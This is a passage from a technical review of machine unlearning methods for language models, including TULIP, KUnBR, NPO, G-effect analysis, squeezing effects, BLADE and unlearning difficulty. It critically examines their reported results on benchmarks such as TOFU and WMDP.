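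On its own, the recipient predicted 61% of the words and word fragments in the forget answers, presumably because many follow from grammar or the question. With the transplanted states, it predicted 100%. Since it had never been trained on these authors, its own layers couldn't have supplied the missing facts. The main objection to the Unlearning Depth Score, that its recipient already stores the fact, therefore doesn't apply here.

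The 100% figure alone doesn't show where the answer arises, because a transplant at the last layer is almost certain to succeed. The more informative result is how early the transplant begins to work. Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary as the first layer from which the transplant succeeds at that layer and every later one:

$$\ell^\star(x)=\min\{\ell:\text{the recipient predicts } t \text{ from } h_k(x)\text{ for all }k\ge\ell\},$$

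where $t$ is the correct next token and $h_k(x)$ is the source's hidden state at layer $k$. If a transplant works at layer 12, fails at layers 13 and 14, and works from layer 15 onwards, the boundary is 15. Up to the boundary, the model is forming the answer. After it, the remaining layers only read the answer out, which a model without the fact can do equally well.

The boundary varied widely from token to token. Kim and colleagues infer that methods such as RMU, which act at the same layer for the whole forget set, intervene too early for some answers and too late for others. They argue that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout intact, because a retrained model is capable of readout but not formation.

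Formation in this sense includes more than fact lookup. A hidden state at the end of the prompt can contain the answer only after later components have moved it there, so formation ends after the lookup and at least part of the extraction.

### The TULIP method

Finding the exact boundary requires a retrained model. TULIP estimates it with the logit lens instead, as the first layer from which the correct token stays the top prediction through to the end. The loss then acts on the hidden state at the estimated boundary $\hat\ell$:

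$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\!\big(\phi(h_{\hat\ell}(x)),\,w_t\big)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the model's final normalisation step and $w_t$ is the output layer's weight vector for the correct token. The loss is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular, so that the state no longer favours or opposes the answer. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to the boundary. A second term keeps the hidden states for retained data close to the originals at every layer, because a readout layer for one answer may be a formation layer for another.

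The table gives forget quality for the 5% split of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality is the $p$-value from TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, so higher is better. LUNAR moves hidden states towards those that produce refusals.

| Method | No attack | Paraphrased questions | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
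| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

TULIP also kept as much general ability as any other method in this comparison. Its wrong answers sometimes matched the retrained model's exactly. For example, both answered "Anaya Jehangir" when asked for a geology author born in Karachi. But LUNAR scored higher than TULIP when Llama-3.2-3B had to forget 10% of the authors (0.37 against 0.16).

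Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduced TULIP's score to 0.30. Kim and colleagues suggest that its update is too localised to survive coarse rounding. At that score, the test still found no significant difference from retraining, but an update that rounding partly undoes probably hasn't deleted the knowledge.

For WMDP, training used raw documents and testing used separately written multiple-choice questions, so forgetting had to carry over to a new format. Accuracy on cybersecurity fell from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the MMLU score hardly changed. Accuracy on biology fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, more than with any of the other methods, but it stayed well above guessing, and the MMLU score dropped by six points. Kim and colleagues say that TULIP removes the underlying knowledge, but the biology result doesn't fully support this.

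There is better evidence for choosing the layer separately for each answer. Applying TULIP's loss at the same layer for all inputs gave the best forget quality near the second-to-last layer, but choosing the layer individually did better. Moving the loss a fixed number of layers earlier or later than each estimated boundary also lowered forget quality. Applying other methods' losses at the estimated boundaries raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39 for RMU and from 0.39 to 0.55 for NPO. These comparisons come from single runs, and forget quality varied considerably between seeds.

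TULIP may still leave the lookup intact. Its loss affects every layer below the boundary, and training could lower that loss by disrupting the transfer of the answer to the last position. The fact would then remain in the hidden state for the subject's name, which is the weakness that Guo and colleagues found in output tracing. Probing that hidden state would test this directly. Another test would be to transplant states from the unlearned model, including those at the subject's name, into the recipient that never learned the fact.

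### Selecting blocks by knowledge density

KUnBR, which Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, propose, selects whole groups of layers by their gradients. The knowledge density of layer $l$ is the sum of the absolute gradients of the forget loss over its weights $\theta_l$, averaged over the forget set:

$$K_l=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}L_f\rVert_1.$$

After a first round of gradient difference, KUnBR divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers and selects those with the highest density. It inserts each selected block into the original model, freezes the other layers and continues unlearning, then returns the block to the unlearned model. This is meant to stop other layers from hiding the knowledge, so that the block has to change.

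KUnBR resisted relearning well in several tests. On questions about the years of historical events, retraining Llama-3-8B on part of the forget set brought accuracy on the rest to 36.0% after KUnBR, compared with 68.3% after gradient difference alone. But on invented birthdays with Zephyr-7B, KUnBR had no advantage (47.1% against 46.5%).

The evidence that density identifies the right blocks is weaker. Selecting by density did lower forget accuracy more than selecting the first blocks, the last blocks or all blocks evenly. But density was highest in the last two layers, which the researchers excluded because they attribute the high values to the layers' role in producing output. By their own account, then, a large gradient doesn't always indicate stored knowledge. With the default settings, KUnBR rules out the last of eight blocks and selects six of the other seven, so the ranking only decides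 which one to leave out.

Varying the number of blocks produced no clear pattern either. With 16 blocks, accuracy after relearning was 24.7% when KUnBR selected the top quarter, 50.0% when it selected the top half and 15.2% when it selected the top three quarters. Re-insertion probably contributes more than the ranking. Its effect is also uncertain, because KUnBR gave the retain loss a tenth of the weight used in the gradient-difference baseline, which could by itself have made the forgetting stronger.

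## How the unlearning objective drives the weights

In most experiments with saliency masks, random value vectors and frozen layers, the choice of which weights to update mattered less than researchers had expected. The loss may matter more, because it sets the direction of every update and determines whether the updates ever stop. Researchers study its effect by tracking gradients, answer probabilities and damage to other abilities throughout an unlearning run.

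### The collapse of gradient ascent

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that gradient ascent is not the inverse of training, although it is meant to undo it. Training followed gradients from the whole data set through a long series of different weights, whereas ascent starts from the final weights and uses gradients from the forget set alone.

It also has no natural stopping point. A language model computes a score $z_v$ for every possible next token $v$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If a step of gradient ascent against the token $y$ acted directly on the scores, it would change them by

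$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=\eta\,p_v\quad(v\neq y).$$

The score of $y$ falls by only $0.01\eta$ when $p_y$ is 0.99, but by $0.99\eta$ when $p_y$ is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score fastest once the model has stopped giving the answer, whereas ordinary training slows down as the model learns it.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO in 2024, called the result catastrophic collapse. They removed TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat over ten epochs and tracked forget quality, TOFU's $p$-value. With 1% of the authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply, whether or not the loss included a retain term. With 5% or 10%, it rose but fell again before reaching 0.05. Under plain gradient ascent, utility dropped to zero. Developers can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping point. Developers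 can't use forget quality to find that point in practice, because computing it requires a retrained model.

### NPO's adaptive weight

NPO slows this process down. Let $p$ be the current probability of a forget answer and $q$ its probability in the original model. The NPO loss for this answer is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+(p/q)^\beta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta\,(p/q)^\beta}{1+(p/q)^\beta}\,\nabla\log p=\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta+q^\beta}\,\nabla\log p.$$

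Since $\nabla\log p$ is the gradient used in gradient ascent, NPO is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that depends on how much the model has forgotten. At the start $p=q$ and the weight is 1, so the two methods take the same first step. Once the answer is ten times less likely ($p=0.1q$), the weight is about 0.18 for $\beta=1$ but about 0.89 for $\beta=0.1$.

Suppose a step with weight 1 always lowers $\log p$ by the same amount, which is roughly true for the scores above once a one-token answer is unlikely. Gradient ascent then needs the same number of steps for every tenfold drop in $p$. NPO with $\beta=1$ needs about eight times as many steps for the second tenfold drop as for the first, and about ten times as many for the third as for the second. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO hardly slows the divergence, because each tenfold drop takes only about 15% more steps than the one before.

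Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples. With gradient ascent, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, but with NPO it grows only logarithmically. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the TOFU runs used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so these rates may not apply to those runs. The training curves are more direct evidence. They show that forget quality with NPO rose to a plateau and stayed there for several epochs.

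Slower divergence has a drawback for long answers, because $p$ is the probability of the whole answer. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes 11% less likely, $p$ falls tenfold and the weight drops to 0.18 for $\beta=1$. NPO can therefore almost stop updating before any token has become much less likely.

Adding a retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 while removing 10% of the authors, forget quality rose, but it fell when they raised the weight to 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO changes the facts, so the answers resemble a retrained model's, which are fluent but wrong.

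### The G-effect

Comparing models before and after unlearning doesn't reveal when the damage happened or which layers were involved. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, propose the gradient effect, or G-effect, which measures how well an unlearning loss aligns with a measure of performance at each step. Let $R(D)$ be the ordinary training loss on a data set $D$ and $L$ the unlearning loss. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $R(D)$ by approximately

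$$-\eta\,e,\qquad e=\nabla R(D)^\top\nabla L,$$

where $e$ is the G-effect. A negative value means that the step makes the model worse on $D$. On the forget set this is the aim, and on other data it is damage. A good objective would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of at least zero on everything else.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the training loss is (2, 1) on the forget set and (1, −1) on the retain set. Gradient ascent reverses the forget gradient to (−2, −1), so its G-effect is −5 on the forget set and −1 on the retain set. An unlearning loss with gradient (−1, −1) would have G-effects of −3 and 0. The model would forget more slowly, but its training loss on the retain set would barely change if the step were small enough.

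The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss, a weakness that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Like the output tests, the G-effect can't be used to distinguish deletion from suppression.

### Results by training step and layer

Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect while unlearning 5% of the author profiles in TOFU from Llama-2-7B, in runs of about 60 steps. With gradient ascent, the G-effect fell from about zero to −350,000 on the forget set, and the effect on other data was just as large or larger. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, forgetting could outweigh the damage, which is why early stopping sometimes works. Both effects later returned towards zero, but by then the accumulated damage was severe. Only the output layer's effect stayed large, probably because rescaling the model's scores could keep lowering the unbounded loss.

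They attribute the collapse to an effect they call inverse confidence. The gradient $\nabla\log p$ equals $\nabla p/p$, and the factor $1/p$ exceeded $10^{17}$ around step 30. This explanation is incomplete, because $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$. In the score formula above, the push on $z_y$ never exceeds $\eta$, however unlikely the answer becomes. The factor $1/p$ therefore keeps the gradient from fading, but can't by itself make it explode.

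The size of the G-effect also overstates the damage per step. For gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set is minus the squared length of the gradient, so a value of −350,000 corresponds to a length of about 590. Wang and colleagues' default settings cap this length at 1 before each update, so the actual steps were far smaller than the full gradient used in the formula would give. The G-effect's sign and timing are therefore safer to compare than its size.

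The effects were largest in the first third of the layers but negligible in the input embeddings. Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly disrupts general knowledge in these early layers. This does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that NPO left hidden states almost unchanged until the late layers, because the two studies measure different things. The G-effect estimates how strongly a change to a layer's weights would affect the loss, and a small change in an early layer can have a large effect because every later layer depends on it. Neither measure identifies where the model stores the forgotten facts.

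### Results by objective

The G-effect of NPO was much smaller than that of gradient ascent and settled sooner, especially with a larger $\beta$. NPO tended to give more weight to examples whose removal did little harm to other data. This might partly be a side effect of forgetting, since an example's weight falls as its answer becomes less likely, which is also when its ascent gradient tends to be large. But NPO also gave moderate weights to some of the examples whose removal did the most harm.

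Wang and colleagues proposed two variants that weight individual tokens. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is now the probability of that token, so tokens the model has already forgotten get little weight. Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies the NPO weight to each token separately. The token weights are hard to interpret. For example, in a sentence about "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO gave low weights to parts of the prize's name and a fairly high weight to "his".

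Training on a substitute answer lowered the original answer's probability for only the first few steps, then began to raise it again. With RMU, forgetting and damage were about equally large, and the result depended heavily on the layer and the distance $c$. During NPO, penalizing departures from the original model's predictions protected other data better than ordinary training on the retain set did. RMU's penalty on changes in activations was unstable.

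The table shows final results for the same task, with the prediction penalty added to every method. Extraction strength should be low for forget answers and high for retain answers. The last column is the logarithm of forget quality, which is at best 0.

| Method | Extraction, forget | Extraction, retain | Utility | Log forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.635 | −32.1 |
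| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.000 | −12.4 |
| Substitute answers | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.647 | −28.8 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.580 | −21.4 |
| NPO | 0.076 | 0.175 | 0.529 | −10.0 |
| WGA | 0.005 | 0.471 | 0.644 | −16.3 |
| TNPO | 0.016 | 0.502 | 0.635 | −32.1 |

The results for substitute answers agree with the G-effect, since the original answers became easier to extract than before unlearning. Like the Unlearning Depth Score, the test supplies the opening words of the response, which is where a refusal would begin.

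WGA and TNPO forgot more than NPO by the extraction measure and kept more of the retain answers. But NPO came closest to the retrained model, while TNPO was as easy to distinguish from the retrained model as the original was. Wang and colleagues treat this as an exception, because methods that removed more usually also matched retraining better in their experiments. They still prefer WGA for its balance of forgetting and retention, which suits their stated goal of full removal.

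### The squeezing effect

Probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others. The lost probability goes mostly to whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and used it to explain why training too long with DPO can make even the preferred answers less likely.

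This follows from the score formula, in which each alternative's score rises by $\eta p_v$, so likely alternatives gain most. The table shows the effect of one large step ($\eta=2$) against "Teln", the first word of the answer to "Which river crosses Tarnholt?", both early and late in unlearning. The starting probabilities are invented.

| First word | Early, before | Early, after | Late, before | Late, after |
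|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teln | 60% | 29% | 1% | 0.03% |
| The | 30% | 59% | 80% | 94% |
| Danube | 8% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| I | 2% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

In the early step, "The" receives more than 90% of the probability that "Teln" loses. The model may then answer "The Teln", which reveals the same fact. In the late step, "Danube" and "I", which could begin a wrong answer or a refusal, also become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes the squeezing as stronger when the suppressed answer is already less likely. A real model's scores share weights, so its updates will not follow the formula exactly.

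*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in unlearning by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to forget 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. The original model answered that one author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability of this sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied "She mainly writes in English."

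This example is weak evidence by itself, because English is also a good guess for a model that knows nothing about the author. Li and colleagues made a larger comparison that included a retrained model. They sampled a range of answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood and had another language model judge how similar they were in meaning to the original answers. The most likely group was the most similar. Answers after NPO were nearly as similar as this group, and much more similar than the retrained model's answers.

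They also found that both gradient ascent and NPO made the most likely group of alternatives more probable early in training. With gradient ascent, these alternatives later became improbable too as the model collapsed, but with NPO they stayed probable. NPO, the more stable method, therefore left paraphrases intact, which is consistent with evidence from paths between models that verbatim recall falls before knowledge does.

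*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes the effect as redistribution instead of removal and argues that some of the probability must reach equivalent answers. That second claim is too strong, since a retrained model's probabilities also add up to one. The problem is that unlearning shifts probability to paraphrases of the fact instead of to the answers that a model trained without it would guess.

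### Penalising likely alternatives

Li and colleagues' remedy also penalises the answers that would otherwise gain probability. One version, BS-S, samples high-probability answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The other, BS-T, works on single tokens and spreads the penalty over the target and the model's $k$ most likely tokens. If $q_v$ is the model's distribution over these $k$ tokens, an alternative's score changes by $\eta(p_v-\lambda q_v)$ instead of $\eta p_v$, where $\lambda$ sets the share of the penalty that goes to the model's own predictions.

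BS-T may do less than intended. When the $k$ most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, $q_v$ is almost equal to $p_v$, so the update is nearly gradient ascent with steps scaled by $1-\lambda$, and likely alternatives still gain probability. Smoothing the model's predictions, which the method allows, would change this. BS-S doesn't have this weakness, because it uses complete alternative answers as targets.

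In Li and colleagues' own tests, both versions steadily lowered the probability of the target and its likely alternatives. On the 10% split of TOFU with the smallest model, the combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.61 for BS-S, 0.59 for BS-T, 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for retraining. On WMDP, BS-S hardly improved forgetting over NPO but preserved more general ability, scoring 0.54 on MMLU against NPO's 0.44. However, a retrained model would also give some of the likely alternatives, so penalising a guess such as "English" moves the model away from the retrained one.

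### Label smoothing

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, try to steer gradient ascent by adding acceptable examples. They pair each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" ones, such as similar questions from the retain set, harmless text by GPT-4o-mini or the answer "I don't know". A smoothing rate $r$ sets the weights,

$$-\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\Big)\ \text{for the forget example},\qquad -\frac{r}{K}\ \text{for each normal one},$$

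where negative weights mean unlearning and positive ones learning. Setting $r=0$ gives gradient ascent. With $K=5$ and $r=-1$, the forget example has a weight of −1.8 and each normal example 0.2, so the model learns the normal examples while unlearning the target more strongly.

In their own tests, Pang and colleagues' method had better forget quality than gradient ascent on two of three models when removing 1% of the authors in TOFU. It scored 0.405 against 0.054 on OPT-2.7B and 0.097 against 0.054 on Phi-1.5B, with similar utility. On Llama-2-7B both methods scored 0.0068, although Pang and colleagues claim the best forget quality on all models. The method's scores are the best from nine smoothing rates.

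The best rates were mostly negative, which fits the idea that learning normal examples helps. But this interpretation is uncertain because the paper's formulas give inconsistent signs for the normal examples' contribution. The method also has no built-in stopping point, since the forget term still has no lower bound. The normal examples can only counteract that term, much as the retain term does in gradient difference.

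### BLADE and its three phases

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, do give the loss a stopping point. They maximise the entropy $H(p_t)$, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token at each position $t$ of the forget text, but only up to a threshold:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac1N\sum_t\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p_t)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\tau=0.5$, the threshold is the uncertainty of a choice among about 179 equally likely tokens. Once the model is that uncertain at a position, the gradient there is exactly zero.

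BLADE also sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the retain loss. Before each forgetting step, it takes a few ordinary training steps on retain data. The forgetting step then includes a penalty whose strength $\lambda$ rises quickly when the retain loss exceeds the limit and falls slowly otherwise. BLADE updates only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and keeps the original weights frozen.

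Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe three phases in their training curves:

1. During warm-up, the forget loss falls while the retain loss stays within its budget.
2. In the "spike-and-ratchet" phase, the retain loss jumps above the budget and pushes $\lambda$ up.
3. During smooth convergence, both losses fall while $\lambda$ stays high.

They report this pattern on all their benchmarks, although the spike came later on MUSE's news articles and on a privacy data set, where forget and retain data overlap more. The rival method PDU, which raises and lowers its penalty at the same rate, kept oscillating. After two successive removal requests on the news articles, PDU's combined score fell from 0.58 to 0.02, while BLADE's stayed above 0.52 through four requests. PDU did slightly better than BLADE on a single request.

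Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' ablations on the Harry Potter books help show which parts of their method matter. The full method had a combined score of 0.823. The score fell only to 0.780 without the stopping threshold and to 0.819 without the training steps on retain data, but it fell to 0.233 without the retain penalty. Replacing the entropy loss with gradient ascent gave 0.160 because the model lost its retained knowledge, and replacing it with NPO gave 0.009 because the model still recited almost everything. They conclude that only a bounded loss that stops by itself works within their framework. The ablations support the retain penalty more clearly than the exact stopping point, and they come from a single seed with settings chosen for the full method.

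These scores don't measure closeness to retraining. On the 1% split of TOFU, BLADE scored 0.808 and the retrained model 0.655, because the score rises as the original answers become less likely. A retrained model remains confident about grammar and common words, whereas BLADE's loss pushes the model toward uncertainty at every position. Whether the loss's gradient is zero also depends only on the model's output, so training can stop while hidden layers still encode the facts. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that BLADE is vulnerable to relearning and suspect that it moves the weights just far enough to remove traces of the facts from the model's token predictions.

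## Why some data and some models resist unlearning

The same unlearning method with the same settings can remove one example from a model and barely affect another. Some explanations point to the data, such as how closely the forget set resembles the retain set or how the training text presented each fact. Others point to the model, including the components it uses to produce an answer and the shape of the loss around its trained weights.

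### Entanglement and memorisation

Early work on this question used image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed that unlearning gets harder the more the forget set is entangled with the retain set and the more the model has memorised the forget set.

Two sets are entangled if the original model represents them similarly. Let $\phi_i$ be the features of image $i$ in the last hidden layer, and let $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ be the average features of the retain set, the forget set and all the data. The entanglement score is

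$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

It is high when the sets are widely spread but their averages lie close together.

A model has memorised an example if it gets the example right only because it trained on it. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the training algorithm, the memorisation score is

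$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores close to 1, and a typical one with the right label scores close to 0.

To measure success, Zhao and colleagues compared the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain and test sets. They subtracted each difference from 1 and multiplied the results. Differences of 10, 0 and 5 percentage points would give $0.9\times1\times0.95=0.855$. The table shows this score for forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images.

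| Method | Low entanglement | High entanglement | Low memorisation | High memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.760 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.988 | 0.780 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.965 | 0.661 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.618 | 0.774 | 0.886 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.443 | 0.709 | 0.877 |

The retrained models' accuracy, in the first row, explains much of the memorisation result. These models correctly classify 99.7% of the least memorised images, so the original model already behaves almost as if it had never seen them. They correctly classify only 23.4% of the most memorised images, so unlearning has to change the original model's behaviour on those images much more.

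SalUn and random labelling did better on memorised images because they sharply lower accuracy on the forget set. This helps when the retrained model also gets the images wrong but hurts when it gets them right. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, where SalUn's score fell from 0.964 to 0.538 as memorisation increased.

The entanglement result is harder to interpret because the more entangled images were also more memorised (an average memorisation score of 0.39, compared with 0.08 in the least entangled set). Zhao and colleagues treat the two factors as distinct, partly because the most memorised images were less entangled with the retain set than the least memorised ones were. Entanglement and memorisation therefore don't always increase together, but this doesn't establish how much difficulty entanglement causes by itself. Testing that would require forget sets that differ in entanglement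 but have the same level of memorisation.

The findings also led to a procedure that divides a forget set into three groups by memorisation and unlearns them one after another. On CIFAR-10, the best version left the least memorised group alone, applied fine-tuning to the middle group and applied SalUn to the most memorised. It scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning applied to the whole set at once. Fine-tuning applied to three random groups scored only 0.712, so dividing the set does not help by itself.

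By the paper's timings, computing exact memorisation scores for CIFAR-10 took longer than 900 retrainings. Ranking the images by the model's average confidence in the correct label during its original training gave a similar order and took 17% of the time of one retraining.

### The circuit-guided difficulty score

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of resistance to unlearning in the circuits that language models use to produce each answer. Its Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) score rates an example as hard to unlearn if its circuit resembles those of examples that resisted unlearning in trial runs.

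To extract a circuit, they score every connection from one component $u$ to a later component $v$:

$$\mathrm{score}(u\to v)=\Delta a_u\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}.$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the probability of the answer, and $\Delta a_u$ is the change in $u$'s output when the researcher alters the prompt or sets that output to zero. The product estimates how much $m$ would change if only this connection carried the altered output. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs. The circuit is a list of ones and zeros that shows which connections matter.

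The score also needs two reference circuits. Cheng and colleagues run gradient difference on trial forget sets and search for small groups of examples with an especially high or low loss afterwards. They repeat this with five random seeds, keep the examples that appear every time, and extract an easy and a hard reference circuit from the original model. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the similarities of an example's circuit to these two, its score is

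$$\mathrm{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

An example with similarities of 0.9 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=0.2$, which is fairly easy.

Cheng and colleagues describe CUD as a measure that developers can compute before unlearning. This is true of each example's own circuit, but the reference circuits depend on the trial runs. Building the reference circuits took about an hour when the forget set was 10% of TOFU.

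To test the score, they used it to select easier and harder forget sets from TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured forgetting as 100 minus the percentage of word overlap with the original answers. Averaged over four methods, forgetting was 61.1 for the easy set, 57.8 for TOFU's usual forget set and 43.7 for the hard set. Compared with the usual set, every method scored 10 to 18 points lower on the hard set and 0.3 to 7 points higher on the easy set. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more damage to retained answers.

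The circuits of easy and hard examples differed in depth. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, and the table shows how often some of the most distinctive connections appeared in each group.

| Connection | Easy examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| MLP 2 to MLP 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| MLP 4 to MLP 6 | 68.0% | 50.6% |
| MLP 3 to MLP 10 | 21.3% | 38.6% |
| MLP 6 to MLP 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
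| MLP 9 to output | 20.0% | 36.0% |

Examples that were easy to unlearn relied more on short pathways in the early layers, and hard ones on longer pathways that end near the output. Easy circuits also shared a few frequently used connections, whereas hard circuits were spread over many rarer ones. Cheng and colleagues infer that unlearning can disrupt an easy example by changing a few connections but must make coordinated changes to remove a hard one.

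This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not alter any circuits to see whether difficulty changed. The differences are also matters of degree, and the paper picked the largest ones from more than 380,000 possible connections, which tends to exaggerate them. Many unlearning methods change the late layers most, so one might have expected circuits near the output to be the easiest to disrupt.

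Some hard examples may also have answers that are easy to guess. The TOFU test does not include a retrained model, so it counts a partly correct answer as a failure to forget even when a retrained model would also get it partly right. The word "genre" was more prominent among the hard examples than the easy ones, and an author's genre is easier to guess than a parent's name.

CUD also had a correlation of −0.27 with an existing difficulty score, under which an example is hard if small changes to the weights barely affect its probability. Examples that are hard by one score therefore tend slightly to be easy by the other. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture different kinds of difficulty, but then at least one of them must be a poor guide to difficulty in general.

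### How training text affects later unlearning

A developer can choose how to present a fact to a model only before the model learns it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the training text while keeping the facts the same. They used 862 facts about 100 invented people and an extended version of TOFU. They fine-tuned language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on one description of each fact, on several paraphrases of it, or on paragraphs that combined many facts. Then they tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors.

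Their main measure is how selectively the model forgets. They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and plotted the knowledge meant to be kept against the target knowledge, each as a share of its starting level. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate and 1 if only the target disappears.

Training on paraphrases made later unlearning slightly more effective. Wu and colleagues found that it was at least as good as training on single descriptions in 44 of 48 comparisons that used unfamiliar wordings. The largest improvement in selectivity was from 0.60 to 0.70, for the smallest model. This is surprising because models had learned the facts better from the paraphrases. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to unfamiliar wordings an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single descriptions. The experiment does not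 explain why better-learned facts were easier to remove. The paraphrased data also contained more text about each fact, which may have contributed.

Facts that the model had learned from shared paragraphs were harder to remove selectively. In the data about invented people, a paragraph usually contained both facts to forget and facts to keep, and selectivity ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. Wu and colleagues tested two changes:

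- They removed every fact about 12 people, so that whole paragraphs belonged to the forget set. Selectivity improved in all 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.13.
- They kept the original forget set but gave each fact its own sentence within the paragraph. Selectivity improved in all 12 comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.14.

The experiment with separate sentences is the better evidence, because the model had to forget and keep exactly the same facts as before. Removing everything about a person is easier, since the model doesn't have to keep any facts about that person. The sentence experiment is also more direct evidence that entanglement causes difficulty than Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because Wu and colleagues changed the entanglement instead of selecting examples that already differed in it. However, they changed entanglement in the text and did not measure whether the model's features also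 became less entangled.

Neither unlearning method included training on the facts to keep, so adding a retain loss might reduce the problem. The results also come only from fine-tuned models. Wu and colleagues recommend paraphrasing training data and separating facts that someone may later want removed, but concede that removal requests are hard to predict.

### Curvature around the trained model

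Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, ask under what conditions an unlearning update carries the weights away from the minimum that training reached, and when they return to it. The answer depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j},$$

which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. For a model with only one weight, it is a single number, the curvature. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and after a small displacement $w$ from the minimum the gradient is approximately $Hw$.

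A one-dimensional illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the retain loss has curvature 10, the forget loss has curvature 4, both have their minimum at the same point, and the step size is 0.05. Descent on the retain loss pulls the weight back while ascent on the forget loss pushes it away, so each step changes the displacement to

$$w_{k+1}=\big(1-0.05\,(10-4)\big)\,w_k=0.7\,w_k.$$

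After ten steps, less than 3% of the displacement remains. If the forget curvature is 12, the factor is 1.1, and a displacement of 0.01 grows to more than 1 within 50 steps.

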